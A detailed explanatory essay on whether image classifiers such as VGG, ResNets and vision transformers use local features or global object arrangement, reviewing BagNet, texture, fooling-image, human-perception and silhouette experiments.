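BagNet-17 found the important squares better than DeepLIFT, although it had no access to the networks being tested. The ordinary networks therefore rely on many of the same places in the image as BagNet-17. But a network that checked whether two wheels were on either side of a frame would also depend on the wheels, so the test does not show how a network combines what it finds in those places. The deeper networks also kept more of their original confidence than VGG-16, which Brendel and Bethge take as a sign that the deeper networks use relationships over larger distances.

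### Texturised images

The next test changes the arrangement itself. It uses a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed to produce new samples of a texture. They pass a picture through VGG-19, a slightly deeper VGG network, and record which detectors tend to be active together. If *F*ᵢₖ is the output of detector *i* at position *k*, the record for detectors *i* and *j* is

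$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

A Gram matrix has an entry for every pair of detectors in a layer, calculated by multiplying the two detectors' outputs at each position and adding the products. Suppose detector A has outputs of 2, 0 and 1 at three positions, and detector B has 1, 3 and 0. Their entry is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 2. Rearranging the three positions changes only the order of the products, so the sum is still 2.

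The program then starts with random noise and adjusts its pixels until the noise has nearly the same Gram matrices as the picture. When Gatys and colleagues applied this method to an ordinary photograph, the result kept the local layout but lost the global arrangement.

VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% on the original images to 79.4% on texturised versions. Brendel and Bethge say that people find the texturised images much harder, and conclude that VGG relies on statistics of local features instead of global shape.

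The result is strong evidence that VGG-16 can classify images without their original global layout, but the test favours the network in two ways. First, the program builds the images to reproduce the detector statistics of a VGG network, so they preserve what such a network responds to. VGG-16 kept 88% of its accuracy here, whereas networks in the shuffling test described earlier kept 24%. Second, the images may preserve the layout within quite large regions. Gatys and colleagues matched layers up to VGG-19's fourth pooling step, where a unit's receptive field is 124 pixels wide, more than half the width of a standard input image. The region that strongly influences the unit is smaller, but it could still contain a whole head or wheel.

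Gatys and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of ImageNet photographs. Using the last pooling layer alone, it reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the full VGG-19. VGG's later layers therefore gain little from information about where each detector was active. However, detectors at that depth have very large receptive fields, so they may already respond to some arrangements of parts. Their responses can also contain information about absolute position. A yellow box near the bottom left of one source picture reappeared near the bottom left of the generated textures, and Gatys and colleagues traced this to detectors active only along the borders of the image.

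The texturising method does not work for ResNets or DenseNets. Brendel and Bethge suggest this may be because distant parts of the image interact more strongly in those networks. If they are right, this failure is evidence that ResNets depend more on arrangement than VGG does.

Later work suggests a different cause. In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) studied a related method that uses Gram matrices to give one picture the style of another. It also works well with VGG and badly with ResNets. They traced the difference mainly to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These connections let a few detector outputs grow very large, so the program mostly reproduces a few dominant patterns. Removing the connections from a ResNet greatly improved the results, while adding them to a VGG-like network made the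 results much worse.

Wang and colleagues observed this in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about objects or their parts, so the failure in ResNets is poor evidence that ResNets use the arrangement of parts. The explanation for style transfer may not fully apply to texturised images, since Gatys and colleagues could not generate textures at all with a randomly weighted VGG.

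### Do distant parts interact?

To check an arrangement, a network has to combine information from separate parts of the image. In a BagNet, the effect of covering one part does not depend on whether another part is visible, provided the two are far enough apart. If *z*(*x*) is a class's logit for image *x*, and *x* + *δ*ᵢ is the same image with part *i* covered, then

$$z(x) - z\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[z(x) - z(x + \delta_i)\big]$$

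In the earlier bicycle example, each wheel added 0.8 to the logit. Covering either wheel lowers the logit by 0.8 and covering both lowers it by 1.6, so the two sides of the equation are equal. Now suppose a different network adds 2 to the logit only if both wheels are present. Covering either wheel lowers the logit by 2, so the separate effects sum to 4, but covering both wheels lowers it by only 2.

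Brendel and Bethge divided images into squares and covered every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image, with its average colour. They measured the effect of covering these squares one at a time and all together, and calculated the correlation between the sum of the individual effects and the joint effect. They repeated this with squares of different sizes, which also changed the distance between the covered areas.

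VGG-16 had few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. These stronger interactions are the paper's most direct evidence against treating all ordinary networks as large BagNets.

Neither result settles whether a network uses arrangement. Parts can interact even in a network that ignores where they are. For example, a network that only detects whether there is at least one wheel is unaffected when one of two wheels is removed but strongly affected when both are. A high correlation can also occur when parts interact. If the joint effect were always half the sum of the separate effects, the correlation would be perfect even though the effects did not add up. The VGG-16 result fits a network that makes little use of relations between distant parts, and it agrees with the result for texturised images.

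### Shared errors

Finally, Brendel and Bethge plotted BagNet-33's top-5 performance on each ImageNet class against that of ordinary networks and found that both had trouble with broadly the same classes. This is limited evidence that the networks use the same method, because image classifiers share many errors whatever their design.

If two classifiers are each right on 75% of images and their errors are independent, they will agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 62.5% of images. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) cites measurements by Mania and colleagues in which agreement between ImageNet models was about 25 percentage points higher than expected by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that convolutional networks agreed with one another more than people did, even when the networks came from different families, such as ResNet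 and VGG.

Some of this agreement comes from the images. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) argues that many images are either easy or very hard for nearly all models, which hides real differences between the models. It also cites an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation images are mislabeled. Two good classifiers can both classify such an image correctly and be marked wrong. Shared errors are therefore weak evidence that VGG or ResNet works like a BagNet.

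### Adding arrangement back

A BagNet lacks two things that an ordinary network has. It cannot relate distant patches, and it cannot detect features larger than a patch. Its lower accuracy could be due to either. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tried to isolate the role of arrangement. They trained networks with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels, then froze them and trained a second network on their outputs. The second network had one of three forms:

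- With 3 × 3 filters, it could combine features from different places.
- With 1 × 1 filters, it added layers but could not combine places.
- With 3 × 3 filters and scrambled input, it received the features in a random order that was the same for every image, so neighbouring features no longer came from neighbouring patches.

Scrambling the features instead of the pixels avoids creating new edges.

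The first form greatly improved the accuracy of networks with small receptive fields on 75,471 line drawings, which have no surface texture. The 1 × 1 version helped only slightly, and the scrambled version helped less than the unscrambled one. On ImageNet and a set of animal photographs, the first form improved accuracy by a relatively small amount, and the scrambled version did not improve it. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use the arrangement of features, but this helps them much less on photographs than on drawings.

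ImageNet classes also differed in how much scrambling affected them. Farahat and colleagues trained the second network on unscrambled features, scrambled the features during testing, and divided each class's score after scrambling by its score before. With 11-pixel receptive fields, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebra were among the least affected classes, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among the most affected.

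Even on the drawings, enlarging the receptive fields beyond 47 × 47 pixels, about 4% of the image, helped little. Farahat and colleagues concluded that the networks used arrangement to build features of intermediate size, and found no evidence that the networks captured the global shape of objects.

### Every image as a bag of cells

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examined modern classifiers from the same point of view, describing them as multi-instance learners. In multi-instance learning, each training example is a bag of items with one label for the whole bag and no indication of which items justify it. Here the bag is an image and the items are the cells of the network's final grid, which was 7 × 7 for the five ImageNet classifiers in the study. The class evidence at each cell, before averaging, gives a separate prediction for that cell.

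All five classifiers gave the correct class in at least one cell on the object in about 94% of images. This is a lenient test, since one correct cell is enough. In ResNet-50, the top prediction was correct in only 34% of the cells on the object. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are difficult to classify, ResNet-50's whole-image accuracy was 7.2%, but at least one cell was correct in 38.9% of images. The study suggests that averaging often obscures correct local evidence.

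Averaging can also produce a wrong label. In one example, an adversarial perturbation aimed at the label "sombrero" changed so many individual cells' predictions that they outweighed the correct ones.

However, these cells are not independent. In Swin and MaxViT, two classifiers that use self-attention, at least one background cell had the object's class as its top prediction in about 90% of images. When the researchers covered the object, this fell to 36% and 38%, so much of the evidence in the background cells came from the object elsewhere in the picture. A grid of local predictions does not prove that each prediction rests on local features, because a cell could reflect the arrangement of the whole object.

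Context alone was enough to identify some classes. With the ball covered, 98% of MaxViT's basketball images still had at least one background cell whose top prediction was "basketball", probably because of the players and the court. MaxViT is far more accurate than the BagNets, but this resembles how they used fingers to identify a fish.

### How accurate is a BagNet by current standards?

The pooling study also gives top-5 accuracies that put the BagNets in perspective.

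| Classifier | ImageNet top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bag-of-features methods before deep learning | up to 75% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.5% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 87.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.1% |
| Swin-B | 96.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.7% |
| MaxViT-B | 96.9% |

BagNet-33 leaves the correct label out of its top five for 12.4% of images, about four times as often as MaxViT-B. The best models are now so accurate that the original labels have become a limitation. Peychev, Müller and colleagues report in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that these models exceed 95% on revised sets of labels, although that figure is not directly comparable with top-5 accuracy.

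Only part of the gap is due to arrangement. Larger receptive fields also allow larger features, and training methods have improved. The ResNet-50 in the pooling study ranked the correct label first for 80.3% of images, while Wang and colleagues report 76% for the same design.

Still, a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% means that most ImageNet photographs can be classified, by that measure, without relating any two features more than 33 pixels apart. This is a property of the dataset and does not prove that other networks ignore arrangement. A person could identify most zebras from a small patch of stripes but would still notice if a zebra's head were on the wrong end.

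## Images synthesised to maximise a class score, and what people see in them

BagNets can classify most ImageNet photographs from small patches, but nearly all of those photographs contain the labelled object. A harder test is to start with no object and search for an image that a network scores highly for a class. If local features are enough for a confident label, some of these images should contain the class's features without anything shaped like the object.

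### Evolving an image

Nguyen and colleagues ran this search on a ready-trained copy of AlexNet, whose top label was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet test images. Their program needed only the network's outputs. It stored the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 classes and repeated four steps:

1. Pick a stored image at random.
2. Change it at random.
3. Run the new image through the network to get its confidence in every class.
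4. Wherever the new image beats the stored image for a class, replace the stored one.

An image that began as a candidate for one class could therefore take over another class and go on improving there.

The program represented images in two ways. One, the pixel encoding, stored three numbers (hue, saturation and brightness) for each of 256 × 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers per image. The numbers started out random and changed independently, so the images looked like television static. At first, each number had a 10% chance of changing in each generation (one batch of new images), and this chance halved every 1,000 generations.

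The pattern encoding stores a small network instead of pixels. This compositional pattern-producing network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one change to the network can alter the whole picture. If it passes the horizontal coordinate through a bell-shaped curve, for example, points at equal distances left and right of the centre get the same value, and the picture becomes symmetrical. A sine wave makes the picture repeat. People had already used such networks to breed recognisable pictures by selecting images by hand, and Nguyen and colleagues hoped that their search would produce recognisable pictures too.

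After 5,000 generations, the pattern encoding reached a median confidence of 88.11% across the classes, with images that people would not identify without being told the label. The pixel encoding reached a median of only 21.59%, even after 20,000 generations, although it found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes.

AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on ImageNet validation photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. This comparison favours the evolved images, because the program kept them for their high scores, while the photographs were not chosen by score.

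Nguyen and colleagues also fooled LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations.

### Which features appeared

Many of the patterned images contain features of the class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "remote control" has a grid of buttons, and the "starfish" combines the orange of the animal with the blue of the sea. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a discriminative classifier needs only distinguishing features like these.

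The similarities and differences among the images also fit this explanation. Within one run, the program produced similar images for three kinds of lizard, and another set of similar images for three small, fluffy dog breeds. A separate run produced different images for the same classes, so more than one set of features must be able to produce a high AlexNet score for each class.

Some of the images were recognisable, including a chain-link fence and a computer keyboard. A chain-link fence is little more than a repeating pattern, so a high score for that image is hardly an error.

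The digit images suggest that the position of a local feature can contribute to the class score. Images that LeNet labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, while those it labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

### Following the gradient

A program with access to the network's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the confidence in a chosen class, instead of trying changes at random. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that confidence, and repeats. This is called gradient ascent. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added and continued until the confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable.

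The images became easier to recognise when the researchers restricted the search. Pulling every pixel slightly back towards the average image at each step produced clearer features and an average confidence of 98.6%. Stronger blurring made some images clearer still, but many classes then never reached 99% confidence. An earlier version of the method, by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, had produced dog faces, cup handles and fox ears. The visible features in such an image therefore depend partly on the restrictions, which matters when researchers use the same technique to study what a detector responds to.

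### Removing the repeated elements

Many patterned images repeat one element. Since the generator tends to produce repetition anyway, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to test whether they contributed to the score. In many images the confidence fell, but only slightly. Simonyan and colleagues' method, which didn't use a pattern generator, had also filled images with repeated features, such as fox ears.

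Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn low-level and middle-level features instead of the global structure of objects. They argue that if AlexNet had learned global structure properly, it should have been less confident about images with endless buttons or many pairs of fox ears, because photographs rarely contain them.

The result fits a network that adds up local evidence, like the classifier in the bicycle example that scored five loose wheels above a bicycle. But the size of the drop is hard to interpret because softmax compresses differences near 100%. Suppose ten copies of an element contribute equally to a class's 8-point logit lead over its only rival, which gives a confidence of 99.97%. Removing five copies cuts the lead to 4 points but lowers the confidence only to 98.2%. Comparing logits would have been more informative, because confidence can fall only slightly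 when half the evidence is lost.

AlexNet's confidence may instead have dropped because removing some of the remote control's buttons left gaps in their regular grid, which would be a form of sensitivity to arrangement. Moving all the buttons to irregular positions without removing any would have helped to separate these explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report such a test.

The high scores of the repetitive images support the conclusion better than the small drop does. AlexNet could evidently assign a high score without a plausible whole object. Arrangement may still have affected the score, since a well-arranged image with the same features might have scored higher.

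### Do the images fool other networks?

If evolved images contain features that distinguish a class, they should also fool networks that did not guide their evolution. Nguyen and colleagues trained two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. On average, 64.4% of the images evolved for one network got the same top label from the other, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. However, only 6.1% got at least 99% confidence from both. Of the images with matching labels, 96.6% scored higher on the network that had guided their evolution.

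Agreement was lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same top label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's top label on 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. So the images probably rely both on features that several networks use and on peculiarities of one network.

The researchers then evolved images against three networks at once, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, using the average of their confidences as the score. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored at least 90%. Those images fooled all three networks, because the average can only reach 90% if each network gives the class at least 70%. The median score across all classes was 65.2%. This is weaker evidence that all three were fooled, since two nearly certain networks could produce that score even if the third gave the class almost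 no probability. CaffeNet also differs only slightly from AlexNet, so the three networks represent little more than two designs.

### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues' retrained ImageNet network, described earlier, gave newly evolved images a median confidence of only 11.7%. Its extra class of fooling images was about seven times as large as an ordinary class, and the researchers report that retraining did not prevent fooling without this imbalance. Retraining left the error rate on the original validation photographs unchanged at 42.6%.

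Retraining did not help on handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images to the training set in the first round and 1,000 in each later round, until they made up about a quarter of the set. The network's median confidence in the new fooling images dipped to 72.5% in one round and 76.1% in another, but it was 99.15% for the last network. The researchers suspect that the generator's pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the retrained ImageNet network had learned the generator's style.

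A network that has learned to recognise one generator's style may still be fooled by images from another source. Nguyen and colleagues tested the retrained networks only on images made with the pattern encoding.

### Tests on newer networks

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two newer networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a simpler search, which starts with a black image and repeatedly changes one randomly chosen colour value (the red, green or blue of one pixel) to a random level. It keeps each change only if the network's confidence in the chosen class rises. The result is a nearly black image with scattered coloured dots.

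The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A query is one image run through the network.

| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel encoding | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Pixel encoding | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Pattern encoding | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Pattern encoding | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
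| Coloured dots | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

With searches of the original length, the AlexNet results are close to those of Nguyen and colleagues. With about six times as many queries, static slightly outperformed the pattern encoding on AlexNet, so its low median in the shorter searches is not evidence that static rarely works on a network trained on photographs. Patterns such as stitching may make the search faster, but a network can reach high confidence without them.

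ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three models to fool with static and dots, although it can relate distant patches of an image from its first layer onward. It can therefore use the arrangement of an image's parts, but evidently does not need it to assign a class. Gupta and colleagues tested only one trained copy of one transformer, so the cause could be its training rather than its design.

The dots changed only about 1% to 4% of the pixels. Mean confidence was below the median for AlexNet (75%) and ResNet-50 (80%), so the search did not reach high confidence for some classes. For ViT-B/16, the mean was 99%.

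Retraining gave little protection in these tests. Gupta and colleagues added a fooling class and adjusted only the last layer of each network, which left the feature detectors below it unchanged. The pattern encoding's median confidence fell from 90.8% to 84.0% for AlexNet and from 79.5% to 75.4% for the transformer, but rose from 51.6% to 60.1% for ResNet-50. Retraining clearly worked only against static on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. Dots still reached at least 97% on all three networks when the search had three times as many queries. The earlier drop to 11.7% is consistent with these figures, because Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, so its detectors could change too.

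ViT-B/16 is a 2020 design, so these experiments do not cover the latest classifiers. The closest more recent test is in *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), which used image encoders. These turn a picture into a list of numbers without choosing from a fixed set of classes, and search and filtering systems compare the lists to judge how alike two items are. One encoder, OpenCLIP, can compare a picture with text. Another, DINOv3, was released in 2025 and learned from images alone.

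The researchers used the same kind of search to make a white image match a class. For OpenCLIP, the target was the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name. For DINOv3, it was the average of 50 photographs of the class. After 50,000 attempted changes, the dotted image matched its intended class better than any of the other 999 in 94.1% of cases for OpenCLIP and 85.8% for DINOv3. The search altered less than 1% of the colour values on average. Images with the same number of random dots did no better than chance.

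On average, OpenCLIP's scores for similarity to the class text were higher for the dotted images than for real photographs of the class. Gupta and colleagues did not convert these scores into a classifier's confidence. Slight cropping or mild image compression greatly reduced the effect, and only 1.1% of the dotted images made for one version of OpenCLIP worked on another version that uses larger patches.

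That is far less transfer than Nguyen and colleagues found with their patterned images, even between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The networks and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that dots mostly exploit the peculiarities of one model, while patterns also contain features that different models share. *SPOOK* also reports that blending a dotted image with a photograph of the same class often reduced the similarity below that of either image alone. This supports the same conclusion, because blending should not have had this effect if the dots were a faint version of the evidence in the photograph.

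The dots may still activate detectors inside the network, but they contain nothing that looks like a wheel rim or a patch of fur. They show that a network can be highly confident without such visible local features. Those features could still be sufficient for high confidence, but a fooling image is evidence of this only if it visibly contains them.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered photographs heavily while keeping a network's correct label at about 100% confidence. A second network with a different design correctly classified 48.5% of the most heavily altered of the small colour photographs. Random noise of the same overall size reduced its accuracy to about 15%, so the altered photographs still contained usable evidence of the object. Borji tested human recognition directly with only five people, but two larger studies have examined what people see in fooling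 images.

### Can people guess the network's label?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to guess its labels. In the first experiment, 185 people saw 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' patterned images. Each image came with two labels, AlexNet's own and one chosen at random from its labels for the other 47. People picked AlexNet's label for the image 74% of the time, where 50% would be expected by chance, and they chose it more often than the random label for 45 of the 48 images.

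A crude match could produce this result, since someone might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob only because bagels are that colour. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which was "pretzel" for the bagel image. Even then, 91% of participants chose AlexNet's first choice more often than chance.

Zhou and Firestone also showed participants all 48 labels at once. In one version, people guessed the machine's answer, and in the other, they answered "What is this?" About nine in ten participants in each version matched AlexNet more often than chance. In a further experiment, participants saw eight static images together and chose the one that best fitted a label such as "robin", which came with five photographs of robins. Of these participants, 81% did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone note that a small object, often near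 the centre, is visible in each of these images on very close inspection.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers objected to how Zhou and Firestone counted people who agreed with the network. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser matches the network once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with it, plus half of those with exactly one. About 45% of participants guessing at random would then count as agreeing, made up of the 26% who would match at least twice and half of the 37% who would match exactly once.

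The table compares the two measures for all eight of Zhou and Firestone's experiments. The last three used perturbed or otherwise altered images of recognisable objects instead of fooling images.

| Experiment | Participants above chance | Mean agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, random second label | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned images, network's top two labels | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
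| Patterned images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static images, eight to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered 3D objects with altered surfaces | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

When people chose from 48 labels, they agreed with AlexNet on about five of the 48 images, and none of the 335 participants agreed with it on half of them. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement was at or below chance for 21 images, and that most people chose AlexNet's label for only one image, the chain-link fence. For at least three-quarters of the images, people's most common answer was different from AlexNet's.

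The mean is still nearly five times chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using features such as colour or curvature to rule out unsuitable labels, and ran new experiments to check.

### What happens when the alternatives are harder

In the first experiment, people chose between four labels for each of ten of the same patterned images, so guessing would match the network's label 25% of the time. One group of 100 people saw the network's label and three random ones. For another 100, the researchers chose alternatives that shared visible features with the image. For example, an image of a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", came with the options "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were similar. The network had all of these labels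 available and had assigned its own choice more than 99% confidence for each image.

This result weakens Zhou and Firestone's comparison between the network's first and second choices. When a network gives its first choice more than 99% confidence, its second choice gets less than 1% and may not be the alternative a person would find most tempting.

The next experiment compared different images of the same class. Nguyen and colleagues' program had produced five for each class, and a separate group of people picked the ones that looked most and least like it. When the alternative labels were random, people agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident in both. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that people can see any resemblance to the class.

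Dujmović and colleagues then compared four kinds of evolved images, using ten labels for each. Agreement was about 26% for images evolved to fool an ImageNet network. For digit images made with the pattern encoding, it was only slightly above the 10% expected by chance, and for digit images made of static, it was no better than chance.

They also made new static images by following the gradient for AlexNet and ResNet-18 until the confidence passed 99%. Participants saw three of these images with photographs of a class and picked the image that belonged to that class. Their choices were at chance for both networks, and no single image was matched significantly better than chance. Zhou and Firestone's participants had done better with evolved static images. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten crops of each evolved image. A pattern that works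 only at exact pixel positions would score badly on shifted crops, so the search may have favoured larger structures that people can faintly see.

The limits of human eyesight could also explain some of the failures, since a network receives exact pixel values while people may miss fine detail. Zhou and Firestone raise this possibility for small perturbations. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same program produced both images that people could match to a label and images that they could not. They see no obvious reason why only the unmatched images should depend on detail people can't see. This reply is good for patterned images but weaker for static made by gradient ascent.

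The last experiment used 20 evolved images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, with a median confidence of 92.6%. If such images contained features that any good visual system relies on, people should have agreed with the networks more often. People again did well when the alternatives were random, but fell below chance when the alternatives resembled the image.

The design made this last result more likely, because the researchers had chosen the competing labels from what another 20 people said they saw in each image. They had also removed images that plainly showed the class. Agreement near or below chance in these conditions means that people did not favour the network's label over the competing ones, but the image may still contain some of the class's features.

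Much of Zhou and Firestone's finding holds despite this criticism. People can see some resemblance to the class in many patterned images, and they chose the network's label about twice as often as chance even in the reply's test with random alternatives. Zhou and Firestone's broader suggestion that people and networks classify these images in similar ways has much less support. They themselves doubt that participants truly recognised most of the objects, and they compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier with no "none of these" option cannot make that distinction, and the participants also had to choose a label.

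The "volcano" image illustrates what the feature-detector account predicts. It contains a visible glowing orange curve like those on real volcanoes, but the curve fits a table lamp or a missile about as well. People given those options had little basis for choosing "volcano", while the network assigned that label more than 99% confidence. The gradient-made static images got equally high confidence but had no feature that people could match to the class, so they need a different explanation.

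## Pictures with scrambled parts or swapped surfaces

When a search program chooses every pixel, the resulting image may depend on quirks of the network that have little to do with objects. Researchers can test the role of arrangement more directly by changing one thing about a recognisable object. Some have moved the parts while keeping the local features, and others have replaced the surface while keeping the shape.

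### Scrambled silhouettes

Baker and colleagues first tested whether AlexNet and VGG-19 could recognise silhouettes. For 40 black silhouettes on white, VGG-19 had the correct class among its top five predictions 20 times and AlexNet 15 times. When the same shapes were white on black or red on white, the number of successes fell to seven and nine. The networks did much worse on thin outline drawings of objects. VGG-19's top five included the correct class for only two of 40 drawings and "envelope" for 19.

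Some errors suggested that the networks were not using the whole outline. One silhouette showed a bear whose outline had mostly straight edges. People still saw a bear, but the network's top five labels included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". Baker and colleagues suspected that the network was responding to short stretches of the outline without relating them to one another.

To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version, they rearranged the parts but kept most of the local contours. In the other, they kept the overall outline but gave it a sawtooth edge. For each version, a different group of ten students wrote down what they saw.

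| Silhouettes | VGG-19, correct label in top five | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 of 6 | 97% | 95% |
| Parts scrambled | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

The human scores for intact silhouettes come from 24 other objects that the first group saw in the same sessions. The 28% cited earlier for scrambled shapes comes from the paper's abstract and matches neither figure in the results. VGG-19 failed on only one object with scrambled parts, the shirt, and its top five labels for it included "sweatshirt".

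VGG-19 did not need the original outline to rank the right class highly, but scrambling did lower its confidence. The average probability of the correct label was 2.26 times as high for the intact silhouettes as for the scrambled ones, and 58.7 times as high as for the sawtooth versions. When a class has a low probability, dividing that probability by 2.26 is equivalent to lowering its logit by about 0.8 relative to the others, and dividing it by 58.7 is equivalent to lowering it by about 4.1. The local change therefore had a much larger effect than scrambling. Some of the effect of scrambling may be due to damaged contours where the parts were cut.

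A follow-up, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, describes the earlier work as showing that networks have "no sensitivity to global object shape". Six silhouettes and one network are a small basis for that conclusion, especially since the researchers chose silhouettes that VGG-19 already classified correctly.

The comparison with people is also uneven. VGG-19 had five guesses from a fixed list, while each person gave one answer in their own words. One participant described the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar, and all of them said that the scrambled objects were not real examples of their class, which VGG-19 had no way to express. The participants' scores were therefore low partly because they were unwilling to call a collection of parts by the object's name.

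The sawtooth edge replaced the original local contours with new ones, and VGG-19 often labelled these silhouettes as curly-haired dogs, such as poodles. This failure shows that misleading local contours can outweigh a correct global shape, but the network may still give global shape some weight.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, made a similar comparison with animal silhouettes. They disrupted the arrangement of each animal's features but preserved the features themselves. Elder calls the results "Frankensteins" and describes them in York University's *Research: Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* as objects "taken apart and put back together the wrong way around". Baker's (2022) dataset, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception*, also includes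 a condition with fragmented animals.

The Frankensteins confused people but not the networks. According to York University, changes to training and design meant to make the networks more like the brain did not make them sensitive to arrangement. None of the networks accurately predicted people's answers to individual images. These results extend the earlier finding beyond VGG-19 and six hand-picked shapes, but they still concern silhouettes, which are unlike most training photographs.

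### Evidence that networks use shape

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, had come to a more favourable view of networks. They showed CaffeNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet 61 drawings of everyday objects, each in colour, in greyscale and as a silhouette. The networks named 80–90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 points in greyscale and by another 30 for silhouettes, to the figure of about 40% mentioned earlier. Some mistakes involved similar shapes, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, but others had no obvious explanation, such as "whistle" for a lion.

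They also used nine invented shapes, each tall, square or wide, with a spiky, smooth or cube-like contour. People grouped the shapes mainly by contour. In the networks' upper layers, shapes with similar contours likewise produced similar activity. In earlier layers and simpler vision programs, similarity tended to depend on how much the shapes' pixels overlapped.

Kubilius and colleagues call the grouping by contour "perceived shape". However, a short stretch of outline is enough to show spikiness, though not tallness, which depends on the whole object. A network with good detectors for local shape could therefore match people's grouping without representing global shape.

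Another experiment used 22 sets of simple solids, each with a basic solid and two variants. One variant changed a property that usually stays the same when the viewpoint changes, such as whether edges are straight or curved. The other changed a measurement such as size or proportion. People notice the first kind of change more readily, even when it alters the picture no more than the second. The networks' activity also tended to change more for the first kind, but the networks had some trouble telling a straight main axis from a curved one, which people do easily.

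These experiments show that networks learn useful information about contours, but none of the experiments rearranged an object's parts. Their results are compatible with those for scrambled silhouettes, because a network can respond to a spike or a curved edge while giving little weight to its position on the object.

### The cue-conflict test

Researchers can also study what a network uses to classify images by combining the shape of one object with the surface of another. Baker and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with textures from other objects, for example giving a teapot the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five images, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31.

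The class matching the shape had a higher probability than the class matching the texture for 14 of 20 man-made objects, but only three of 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that tools and instruments have more distinctive local contours, such as the long thin tubes of a trombone, while many animals have similar legs and bodies.

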